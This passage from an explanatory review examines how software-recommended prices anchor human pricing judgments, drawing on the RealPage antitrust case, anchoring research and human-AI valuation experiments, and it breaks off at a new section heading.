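# How displayed software prices anchor human pricing judgment, and whether asking for the human price first restores a check

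## What is anchoring on a software price, and how is it measured?

Pricing software estimates what an apartment, hotel room, house or used car will fetch. At many firms, an employee sees this recommended price and can accept, change or reject it before the firm sets the final price. This review is useful if the employee notices things the software missed. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. An employee who sees the software's price before making her own estimate may therefore settle close to it for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

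A final price close to the software's is weak evidence of anchoring by itself. The reviewer may have sensibly relied on a good forecast, or may have clicked "accept" because entering and defending another number takes time. The cause matters because a firm might hide the recommended price for a while if its reviewers are anchored, but should make rejection easier if they are hurried. If they are relying on a good forecast, the firm should probably leave them alone.

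### One rent, from the model to the lease

Apartment rents show this process in unusual detail because an American antitrust case made the workings of one pricing product public. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords revenue management software, which forecasts demand and proposes rents. The description below is the plaintiffs' account, taken from their amended complaint of January 2025 in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

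Every night the software forecasts how many apartments will fall vacant at a property and how many applications will arrive. It checks whether leasing is on track and computes a recommended rent for each floor plan, a group of similar units. In the morning the property manager accepts that rent, keeps the previous day's rent or enters a different one. She can accept recommendations in bulk but not reject them in bulk. Each rejection requires "specific business commentary", which goes to a RealPage pricing advisor or, at some landlords, to an in-house revenue manager. If the advisor disagrees with her, the matter goes to her regional manager. The software then converts the floor plan price into a rent for every unit and lease length, adjusting for factors such as the view and how long the unit has stood empty. Landlords can also switch on an auto-accept function, which adopts any recommendation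 within set limits (by default, a change of 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week).

At the end of this sequence, the firm can say that a human decided. RealPage, as quoted by the law firm Patterson Belknap, says customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject software price recommendations". That claim matters legally because, as the head of the antitrust division said when the Justice Department announced its settlement with RealPage, "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions." If property managers form their own view of the rent, the software is one source of information among several. If they don't, rival landlords who license the same product come close to letting the same model set their prices. The Justice Department alleged something close to the latter, and argued that a landlord who enables auto-accept "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage"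 within the auto-accept limits.

Most of the settlement restricts the use of competitors' private data, but part of it concerns landlords' review of recommended prices. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not impede landlords' ability to override a recommended price, require them to accept its prices, or reward them for doing so. Each landlord must also set its own auto-accept limits. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

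These rules on the review reduce what economists call an adjustment cost, the time and effort of changing a price. This cost can make a person keep or copy a price without believing it is right. The rules do not set the order of events, so a tool can follow all of them and still use a software-first workflow, in which the manager sees the recommended price before forming her own. In a human-first workflow, she records a price, called her first price, before the software shows its recommendation, and sets the final price afterwards.

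The argument for asking for the human price first is that it provides an independent check, a second price whose errors do not come from the first. When the two prices are independent, a gap between them means that at least one is off and the item deserves another look. But if the software's price has influenced the manager's, the gap shrinks whether or not the software is right, so agreement is no longer good evidence that the price is correct.

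### What counts as anchoring

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a general-knowledge question rather than a price. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values". Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

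People can also anchor on a figure they produce themselves. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the first few multiplications, which students carried out and then failed to extrapolate far enough. Any workflow that begins by asking for a person's own preliminary figure can therefore introduce an anchor too.

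Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that researchers have used the word "anchoring" for an experimental procedure, its result and the mental process behind that result. Only the result matters for measurement. For recommended prices, it should be defined as how far a number seen beforehand moves a later estimate toward it, beyond what the number's information justifies. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information, so any movement toward it is a bias. Chapman and Johnson confine their review to uninformative numbers largely for this reason. They also want to exclude participants who treat the number as a hint because they assume the experimenter would not mention it otherwise.

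A recommended price does carry useful information, because its makers built it from data on leases or sales, and a reviewer who ignored it entirely would often do worse. Some movement toward it is therefore correct, and only the excess counts as anchoring. In other respects, the pricing screen is fairly similar to the laboratory setup. Most anchoring experiments ask people to compare the anchor with a quantity before estimating that quantity, and deciding whether to accept or override a recommended price invites much the same comparison. Chapman and Johnson also conclude that anchors have most influence when they could serve as the answer. In a survey they cite, Toronto residents first considered paying either $25 or $200 toward cleaning up lakes. Their estimates of the average resident's contribution then differed widely ($14 against $36), but their estimates of the percentage of residents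 who would pay $100 hardly differed (24 against 29 percent). A recommended rent could serve as the manager's answer, since it is in the same currency and refers to the same apartment.

In the best-known test with prices, Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), real estate agents and students toured a house and appraised it. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price, which varied by group. Higher listing prices led to higher appraisals among both agents and students. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw the lowest listing price, $119,900, valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw the highest, $149,900, valued it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in listing price thus went with a $14,550 difference in the agents' average valuations.

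Neither group copied the listing price. Agents in the high group gave estimates about 14 percent below it, so anyone looking at that group alone might have thought they had judged independently. The anchoring effect is visible only when the two groups are compared. Likewise, a manager who overrides pricing software's recommendation by a wide margin may still have chosen a price closer to it than she would have without seeing it.

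This experiment applies only partly to software prices, because its anchor was a seller's asking price. Agents know that sellers have a motive to ask for too much, whereas a recommended price has the authority of a forecast, which could make its influence both stronger and better justified. One advantage over field data from pricing tools is that participants had to produce their own valuation and had no "accept" button, so the wish to save a few clicks cannot explain the result.

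### Three measures and their blind spots

Researchers who study advice usually start from a person's first estimate and ask how far she moves. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an appraiser values a house at $200,000, then sees a software price of $240,000 and settles on $230,000. She has moved $30,000 of the $40,000 difference, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she copied it.

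The measure can describe individuals, but it requires a first estimate, which a software-first workflow never produces. The firm's records would contain only the recommended price of $240,000 and the final price of $230,000. Those two figures fit an appraiser who would have said $200,000 on her own (a weight of 0.75), one who would have said $220,000 (0.5), and one who already had $230,000 in mind and ignored the software (0). The same problem affects statistics on how often final prices match recommendations. More than 85 percent of final floor plan prices fall within 5 percent of RealPage's recommendation. The Justice Department treats this as a sign of influence, and it may well be, but managers who knew their market could have produced similar figures unaided.

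Even where a first estimate exists, the weight of advice can mislead when that estimate is already close to the software's price. An appraiser who goes from $238,000 to $242,000 after seeing $240,000 gets a weight of 2, though her estimate has barely changed. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. The measure also doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look. Some people revise an estimate whenever someone asks them to reconsider, and finding out how many requires a comparison group that reconsiders without advice.

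The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. Because it compares groups, it doesn't require a first estimate made before seeing the anchor. Suppose two groups price the same house. One sees a software price of $220,000 and estimates $210,000 on average, and the other sees $260,000 and estimates $234,000. The index is 24,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.6. The agents' figures from Northcraft and Neale give an index of 0.49, and the wheel-of-fortune experiment gives 0.36, using medians instead of averages. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, reports 67 percent for the agents.

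The index describes a group, and the same value can result from very different individual behavior. In the example above, every participant might have had $195,000 in mind and moved 60 percent of the way toward the software's price. Alternatively, six in ten might have copied that price outright while the other four stuck to $195,000. Both patterns yield averages of exactly $210,000 and $234,000. The first looks like an influence on judgment, and the second looks more like most people avoiding the effort of judging, so a firm that knew only the index would not know which problem it had. The value also depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment on the pricing of lotteries in which anchors of up to 28 times a lottery's expected value still moved people's answers, but the proportional effect was smaller at the far extremes. Measuring the index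 also requires showing different people different prices for the same item, whereas a working pricing tool normally shows only one.

Economists tend to measure anchoring in real market data with pass-through, the percentage change in the human's price that follows a one percent change in the software's price. If a one percent rise in the recommended price, from $240,000 to $242,400, causes the reviewer to raise their price from $230,000 to $231,380, pass-through is 0.6. This measure requires neither a first estimate from the reviewer nor a laboratory experiment.

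Pass-through alone does not show that the displayed price caused the manager to change hers. Software raises its price when demand rises, and a manager watching the same market would often raise hers the same morning without any software. To isolate the influence of the display, a researcher needs a change in the recommended price that is unrelated to the item's value, such as an error or a revision of the algorithm. Pass-through also does not measure how close the manager's price is to the recommendation. A manager who always prices 5 percent below the recommendation has a pass-through of 1, even though she never accepts it. Pass-through may not even reflect a human judgment. Under RealPage's partial auto-accept setting, as the Justice Department describes it, a recommended increase of 5 percent with a daily limit of 4 percent results in an increase of 4 percent, so measured pass-through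 for that day is 0.8 even though nobody has looked at the price.

None of these measures alone shows that the person made a mistake. The appraiser who moved from $200,000 to $230,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75 whatever the house is worth. The software cut her error from $40,000 to $10,000 if the house is worth $240,000, but raised it from $5,000 to $25,000 if the house is worth $205,000. Telling these cases apart requires an outside standard of value, and researchers commonly use the eventual sale price. That standard is imperfect when buyers and sellers have also seen the software's number.

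## Why does a displayed price pull a human estimate, and when is that a mistake?

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens, but they disagree about how seeing a number changes a person's estimate. The disagreement matters to anyone who designs a pricing screen, because giving reviewers more time, asking them for counterarguments and allowing them larger overrides address different problems. People can also have good reasons to follow a displayed price, or reasons that benefit them but hurt their employer.

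### Three explanations of the pull

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes the process. A person decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, then adjusts in that direction step by step until she reaches a value that seems plausible. A wide range of values usually seems plausible, so she tends to stop at the end of the range nearest the anchor. A property manager who thinks an apartment could rent for anything from $1,900 to $2,100 would stop near $2,100 if the software shows $2,300, and near $1,900 if it shows $1,700.

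If this is right, people who try harder should end up further from the anchor. Yet decades of experiments with rewards for accuracy had found almost no such effect. Simmons and colleagues suspected that people often don't know which way to adjust, and so worry that they have already gone too far. They gave 249 students ten general-knowledge questions, each with an anchor. They told some students whether the right answer was above or below the anchor, and offered some a $100 prize for the most accurate estimates. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but made no detectable difference among the others. Knowing the direction also lowered the average anchoring index from 0.51 to 0.32.

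A manager looking at a recommended price often doesn't know whether it is too high or too low, so a bonus for accurate pricing probably wouldn't help much by itself. It should help more when she has a specific reason to adjust the price up or down, such as a renovation missing from the software's data.

If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should strengthen the pull. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants, which found no effect of time pressure on anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors of about half or twice the true length. The median participant took 124 seconds with a time limit and 266 seconds without one, but anchoring was not significantly stronger in the hurried group. The studies are limited evidence because the hurried group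 in the river study didn't report feeling more hurried, and two of the other studies found little or no anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. Still, they don't support the idea that a slower review would by itself free a manager from the influence of the software's price.

The selective accessibility model explains anchoring through memory instead. A person comparing an item with an anchor considers whether the item might be worth that amount, which brings to mind facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh when she makes her own estimate. For example, a manager who sees a recommended rent of $2,300 thinks of the apartment's new kitchen and view, but if the recommendation is $1,900, she thinks of the street noise.

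Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested a remedy that follows from this model. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some of them that he had thought of about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that the car would fetch 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and cost 4,500 if bought from one. Half of the participants had to give reasons why the experimenter's figure might be wrong before they valued the car, and this reduced the figure's pull. All of the participants had more than five years' experience and could inspect the car, so they were well informed. The researchers acknowledged that some may have echoed the figure out of politeness to a potential customer. That motive should matter less on a pricing screen,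 because software can't be offended.

The equivalent for a pricing tool is to ask the manager, before they decide, why the recommended price might be too high or too low. RealPage allegedly requires managers to write commentary when they reject a recommendation, but that doesn't do this, because only managers who already disagree have to write it.

Most of the evidence is against the memory mechanism. Bahník and Strack (2016) supported it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reporting that anchoring weakens when the estimation question would have brought the same facts to mind anyway. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for the mechanism in the five experiments of *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, a study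 that asked people for examples after they had considered an anchor, also found evidence against it. Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified. Listing counterarguments could still be good practice, since a valid reason to doubt a price is useful however the price influences the estimate.

In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons argue for a simpler explanation: people dislike giving answers that feel extreme, and a displayed number makes answers far from it feel extreme. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, they changed how extreme an adjustment felt without giving people any new information. In one study, participants saw an expert's forecast of the total points in a basketball game and then made their own. They knew that the last digit of their phone number determined how far they could move from the expert's forecast, with limits ranging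 from 6 to 15 points. Of those with a 6-point limit, 44 percent moved by at least 6 points, compared with 57 percent of those with a 15-point limit, even though the payment rule gave people with the tighter limit more reason to move that far.

The effect also appeared without any limits. Lewis and colleagues asked participants whether the number of hits in a baseball game would fall within either 1 or 9 of an expert's forecast, then asked for their own forecasts. These differed from the expert's by an average of 2.8 hits when the question said 1 and 4.0 hits when it said 9. A pricing tool that caps overrides at 5 percent may therefore discourage a permitted change of 4 percent by making it feel drastic. The researchers claim only that this aversion to drastic changes is one cause of anchoring, and it could easily operate alongside insufficient adjustment.

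### Reasons to follow the number anyway

Some starting points should influence the answer. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of someone bidding for a four-bedroom house who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusts for the extra bedroom. People can likewise learn from a recommended price by moving toward it, and the only question is how far to move.

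Saving effort can be reasonable too. If ten minutes of checking would add $2 to expected revenue, the firm should want its manager to accept the recommendation. But adjustment costs sometimes stop her from correcting a price she already thinks is wrong. Economists have measured these costs among hotel managers and found that they are not always small.

Finally, a manager may follow the software because she expects more blame for a mistake made against its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this motive mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person sees an algorithm's recommendation and then chooses between a safe and a risky action. She has the same goals as her employer, except that an error is worse for her if she departed from the recommendation.

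The model's examples are mainly judges and doctors, but it also applies to rents. Suppose a manager can keep a rent that will certainly attract a tenant, or raise it and risk a vacancy. Keeping it when a tenant would have paid the higher rent costs the firm $500, and raising it when no tenant comes costs $1,500. Raising the rent makes sense for the firm as long as the chance of a vacancy is no more than 500 ÷ (500 + 1,500), or 25 percent. Now suppose the software recommends keeping the rent, and the manager would pay $2,000 to avoid the interrogation she would face if she ignored it and the unit stayed vacant. Her cutoff falls to 500 ÷ (500 + 1,500 + 2,000), or 12.5 percent. If she puts the risk at 20 percent after counting the recommendation as evidence, she keeps the rent even though the firm would do better if she raised it.

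The recommendation's extra influence is on her action, not her estimate of the risk, so this isn't anchoring. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty never reduces how often people follow recommendations and never improves results for the employer. In some settings, every possible way of giving recommendations does worse than giving none. They suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, so that people use their own knowledge.

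Their theoretical paper assumes the extra penalty and justifies it by people's fear of audits and by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. According to the plaintiffs, RealPage's process sends a disputed rejection to the manager's regional boss, and that kind of scrutiny could create such a penalty.

### How much weight the software deserves

For a manager who is trying to learn from the software, there is a best weight, and a standard calculation gives it. Suppose she forms a price on her own and then moves a share w of the way toward the software's price. The error in her final price is

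final error = (1 − w) × human error + w × software error

Assume that neither source is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the final error (the square of its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error) is then

(1 − w)² × human variance + w² × software variance

To minimize this, set its derivative with respect to w to zero. That gives w × software variance = (1 − w) × human variance, and therefore

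best weight on the software = human variance ÷ (human variance + software variance)

Suppose an appraiser's errors have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the software's $5,000. In thousands of dollars, the variances are 100 and 25, so the best weight on the software's price is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The appraiser should therefore move 80 percent of the way from her own estimate to the software's price. Her final errors would then have a standard deviation of about $4,500, lower than the software's alone. If she split the difference instead, the standard deviation would be about $5,600, and she would do better to copy the software.

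The formula also shows that some anchoring reduces accuracy only slightly. Copying the software's price gives a standard deviation of $5,000, about 12 percent worse than the best possible, and a weight of 0.6 on the software's price gives the same result. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect excessive reliance on good software, even when the human review contributes nothing.

Independence is a strong assumption, because appraisers and software often rely on the same recent sales and overlook the same defects. If the errors are correlated, the formula becomes

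best weight = (human variance − c) ÷ (human variance + software variance − 2c)

where c is the covariance, the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. With standard deviations of 10 and 5, a correlation of 0.2 raises the best weight from 0.8 to 0.86. At 0.5 it reaches 1, so the appraiser's price adds nothing and she should copy the software. At 0.7 it is 1.18, which means going past the software's price. If she is $10,000 above the software, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is about $1,800 below the software's. This happens because she is less accurate and shares the software's errors. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would stay at 0.5 whatever the correlation, but combining them would help less.

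Even an appraiser who knows the best weight will find it hard to apply if she sees the software's price first, because the formula requires a human price formed without that information. Suppose the software's price has already moved her impression of the house halfway toward it, without her noticing. If she then deliberately gives the software a weight of 0.8, she covers 80 percent of the remaining distance, and the total weight is 0.9. The extra 0.1 is the effect of anchoring, which can add to sensible use of advice by making her count the same evidence twice.

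The best weight is also an average over many houses. If an appraiser knows about a flooded basement that isn't in the software's records, she should give the software's price much less weight for that house, and perhaps nearly full weight for the standard apartment next door. If she applies 0.8 to both, her average is right, but she makes no use of her most valuable information. Finally, the formula depends on the software's actual accuracy, while the appraiser can act only on what she believes it to be. If a vendor exaggerates that accuracy, she can rely on the software too heavily even if her reasoning is sound.

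### A disputed experiment

That last possibility is at the center of a dispute over *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which studied anchoring on an AI model's output. The task did not involve prices. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as past failures and absences, along with the model's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 training cases on which it was.

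In the first experiment, 47 workers then judged 36 new cases. The researchers had reversed the model's prediction in eight cases where it was right, so the displayed predictions were only 58 percent accurate. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They rejected the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time with 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that time helps people adjust away from an anchor, though the trend only just reached statistical significance.

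The second experiment, with 479 workers, tested whether a firm could use this by giving people more time when the model is unsure. The researchers trained a weaker model without three useful facts that the workers could see. One group worked without the model, and the other four saw its predictions. Of those four, one had the same time for every case, one had random amounts of time, one had extra time when the model's confidence was low, and one had that extra time plus a label showing the confidence level. Average accuracy was between 61 and 62 percent in all five groups, compared with 60 percent for the model alone.

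The groups differed more when the model was both wrong and unsure. Workers without the model got 62 percent of these cases right. Workers who saw its predictions got 36 to 38 percent right, or 44 percent with the confidence label. Some of the workers who saw the predictions had the same 25 seconds as those who didn't, so time alone doesn't explain the gap. Rastogi and colleagues took the gap as evidence of anchoring bias.

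Collins objects that the workers acted as they should have, given the information they had. Anyone who believes that a source is 85 percent accurate should usually follow it, and will then share its mistakes. Ignoring the source would avoid those mistakes but also lose its correct answers. The workers who saw the model's predictions did better than the unaided group when the model was right, which is why the groups came out about even overall.

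The researchers' definition of anchoring bias makes his point more precise. In their model, a rational person multiplies the odds from her own evidence by the odds that the AI's answer implies (and by her prior odds, which can be taken as even here). A biased person gives the AI's odds too much weight by raising them to a power greater than 1. Someone who believes the 85 percent figure should treat the AI's answer as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. At the first experiment's true accuracy of 58 percent, the odds are only 1.4 to 1. An observer who used the true figure would calculate that she had raised the odds to about the fifth power, and would conclude that she was extremely biased, even though she had only believed the accuracy figure the researchers gave her.

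The time result doesn't settle whether workers were adjusting from the model's prediction. With 25 seconds instead of 10, people can read more of a student's record and form a better view of their own, so even a perfectly rational worker would reject more wrong predictions. The first experiment had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from escaping the model's influence. Collins adds that workers may have deferred to the prediction unless they saw a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting from it. He also criticizes the lack of preregistration and public data. The null results of Röseler and colleagues cast further doubt on the adjustment explanation, though estimating a river's length is very different from reading a student's record.

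Collins is right that these experiments don't demonstrate anchoring bias, but they don't rule it out either. Workers could have believed the 85 percent claim and also given the predictions more weight than it justified, and their rate of agreement with the model can't show whether they gave them too much weight. Either way, they made errors. Property managers who trust an overrated pricing tool will also set bad rents, but the first remedy is to correct the accuracy claim rather than hide the suggested price.

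His broader claim, that people usually give algorithms too little weight, needs more care. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which combinations of humans and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Too little reliance on the AI would produce that result, but so would overriding its good recommendations and accepting its bad ones. A manager can give the software too little weight on average and still miss the flooded basement because of the price on her screen.

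### How experiments can separate the explanations

Three changes to an experiment help separate anchoring from the other explanations: showing a number that participants know is random, secretly altering the recommendation, and changing when people see it. For each explanation, the table shows the results to expect if it were the only cause.

| Why the final price is close to the number | Openly random number | Secretly altered recommendation | Human price recorded first |
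|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pull remains | More pull than the stated accuracy justifies | Pull weakens |
| Learning from a good source | No pull | As much pull as the stated accuracy justifies | Same final price as with software-first |
| Saving effort | No pull if everyone must produce an estimate | Pull grows with the cost of changing the price | Pull weakens, since people have already done the work |
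| Avoiding blame | No pull if nobody will defend the number | Pull grows with scrutiny of overrides | Pull remains |

Random numbers give the cleanest evidence of anchoring, but their effect on valuations is less reliable than the famous wheel-of-fortune experiment might suggest. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study in which the economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to reproduce a well-known experiment where a random number influenced how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. These results don't show that a plausible price recommendation would be harmless, because a random number is unlike anything on a real pricing screen.

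Altered recommendations are closer to the real situation. The researcher shows some people a price that is, for example, 10 percent too high and others one that is 10 percent too low, and compares their estimates. To avoid the problem with Rastogi and colleagues' design, the accuracy reported to participants has to be that of the prices they see, including the alterations. Varying that accuracy makes the test better still. If an appraiser's own standard deviation is $10,000, the best weight on software with a standard deviation of $5,000 is 0.8, but on software with a standard deviation of $20,000 it is only 0.2. If people understand the difference and still give both tools nearly the same weight, something other than learning from the price is affecting their estimates.

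If one group sees the software's price before estimating and another estimates first, both end up with the same facts and the same recommended price, so someone who weighs evidence correctly should reach the same final price in either order. But the group that estimates first does more work and may become attached to its first price. The researcher can reduce the difference in effort by having everyone type in an estimate, and can reduce fear of blame by keeping estimates confidential and attaching no consequences to departing from the software's price. If people who saw the software's price first still give estimates closer to it, anchoring becomes the more likely explanation, although attachment to a first price could produce the same gap.

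## How far do software prices move estimates in experiments?

Experiments let researchers control which software price people see and when, which a firm's records rarely allow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 online workers. The experiments mainly tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works, but the results are also early evidence on how a displayed price affects estimates. Later experiments add thousands of paired house valuations, a seller's asking price that could draw attention away from the software price, and a market in which rivals react.

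### Apartments in New York

The workers estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and most of them also saw a price from a statistical model. The simplest model used only two of those facts. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another model used all eight. Some workers saw the model's formula as well as its price, while others saw only the price.

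One of the four experiments measured the weight of advice among 999 participants. They practiced on three apartments, then priced twelve more before hearing anything about a model. They then learned about the model and priced the same twelve again, with their earlier estimates and the model's prices in view. One group saw the prices attributed to a human expert, which made no detectable difference to the weight people gave them. People gave similar weight to the model that used two facts about each apartment and showed its formula and the model that used eight facts and hid its formula, although showing the formula did make some difference across all the versions together.

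The researchers calculated the weight of advice from the size of each change and ignored its direction. Suppose a participant starts at $900,000, sees a software price of $1,000,000 and drops to $800,000. Her weight of advice is −1 under the usual formula but 1 under theirs, the same as if she had adopted the software's price. An average calculated this way can overstate how far people moved toward the displayed price.

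In a pilot for this experiment, participants priced one apartment, saw the model's price, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-fact formula gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price, even though they had not yet seen that price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the formula from earlier apartments and were applying it themselves. The main experiment therefore collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model. A property manager who sees recommended rents every morning could similarly learn how the software sets prices. If so, her first price would partly repeat the software's errors, even if she recorded it before seeing the recommendation.

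### When the model was badly wrong

In another of the experiments, 1,250 participants priced ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. About a fifth worked without a model. The others first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its price and gave their own estimate. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw a model were more accurate than people who didn't, but less accurate than the model.

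One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and had sold for $649,000. The two-fact formula gives 2 × $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000, or $1,190,000, which is $541,000 too high. The eight-fact model was about $451,000 too high. People who saw a model gave better estimates than the model, but worse than people who saw no model. The result was the same in a repeat with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, so confusion about New York prices was probably not the cause.

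The same participants therefore gave the software too little weight on ordinary apartments and too much on an unusual one. An average across all the apartments would hide this difference, and a human reviewer could be most useful in the unusual cases.

The researchers suspected anchoring, but the comparison with the unaided group can't establish it, because people who sensibly follow a good model also share its mistakes. Collins raised the same objection to the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

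People who could see the software's formula stayed closer to its price for the last apartment than people who couldn't, which is harder to explain as sensible use of advice. The apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The software priced it at about $1.5 million. People who saw the formula had more reason to doubt this price, because the formula showed that the model would add $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout.

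Another experiment tested this idea with 800 more participants. For apartments with strange layouts, some participants saw a message in red with a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take it into account. Their estimates were further from the software's price than those of people who saw no message, and showing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. The message contained no facts that weren't already on the screen, so at least some of the excessive reliance came from not noticing the unusual layout. Some participants may just have been complying with the request, but that would be acceptable to a firm that wants its reviewers to look harder at strange cases.

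In the weight-of-advice experiment, where people priced every apartment before they saw the model, those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. The researchers think that pricing first may have made people look at each apartment more closely. The experiment also had a shorter training phase and didn't ask people to guess the model's price, so pricing first is only one possible reason for the difference.

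### House prices in Iowa

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to value 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, using six facts about each. Participants then valued the same houses again with the software's price and their own first estimate on the screen. The main analysis covers 421 people in the United States, recruited online.

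To give the software an advantage, the researchers relabeled two of the six facts "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so participants couldn't tell that these were the year of remodeling and a rating of the house's materials and finish. They randomly assigned participants to either a model that used all six facts or one that used only the four that people could understand. They added random noise to the six-fact model's inputs to make the two models about equally accurate, with an average error of about 14 percent of the sale price.

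Some participants also saw an explanation of how many dollars each fact had added to or subtracted from the software's price. Others saw this explanation with highlights on the facts where the software had information that people tend to miss. The table gives each group's results. The two distances are averages, as percentages of the sale price.

| What participants saw | Fall in error (percentage points) | Distance moved from first estimate | Distance left to software's price |
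|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fact model, price only | 6.0 | 37% | 23% |
| Six-fact model, explanation | 5.9 | 43% | 21% |
| Six-fact model, explanation with highlights | 6.9 | 40% | 30% |
| Four-fact model, price only | 6.3 | 43% | 26% |
| Four-fact model, explanation | 6.2 | 46% | 20% |
| Four-fact model, explanation with highlights | 5.3 | 46% | 21% |

Estimates therefore moved a long way and improved in every group. If everyone had ended up between their first estimate and the software's price, the distance they moved and the distance that remained would add up to the original gap, and participants would have closed 57 to 69 percent of it on average. This is only a rough substitute for the weight of advice, because a few extreme answers inflate the averages. In the group with the 30 percent average, for example, three quarters of the final estimates were within about 25 percent of the software's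 price. About a quarter of the final estimates in every group came close to copying the software's price, landing within 3 percent of it.

These distances only measure how close participants' estimates were to the software's price, though Guo and colleagues call them measures of anchoring. The software could interpret two facts that were meaningless to participants, so moving most of the way toward its price was sensible. The group whose errors fell most ended up furthest from the software's price on average, so closeness was not a reliable sign of accuracy either.

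Some of the improvement may not have come from the software. Every participant saw a software price in the second round, so there is no comparison group from which to tell how much people would have improved just by looking at the houses again. The fall in error was also estimated with a statistical model that limits the influence of extreme answers, which is one reason it looks small compared with how far people moved their estimates.

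Excluding some participants may have affected the results slightly too. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full data as 5,244 pairs of estimates from 437 people on 240 houses. The original analysis left out 16 of them because they never revised an estimate, gave long runs of identical answers or made extreme overestimates in both rounds. Excluding people who never revise makes the software look more influential, but with only 16 exclusions, the effect on the averages is probably small.

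Gao and colleagues used these data to study whether a firm should use a person's first estimate, use a software price, or show the person a software price and ask for a revision. They trained a system to choose among these options for each house and tested it on 1,044 judgments by 87 other participants. Even with no penalty for revisions, the system used them for only 29 judgments. It used one of the two software prices for 948 and the person's first estimate for 67. Its average error was about 10.6 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for always using the four-fact model.

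In that test, almost all of the benefit came from choosing well among separate estimates, and almost none came from asking people to revise after seeing the software's price. This would be a good reason to keep the first price on record, but the result is fragile. The same houses appeared in training and testing, and the researchers had to simulate most of the revisions. When they repeated the analysis twice with different random splits of the participants, the system did much better than the four-fact model in one repeat and slightly worse in the other.

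### When software competes with an asking price

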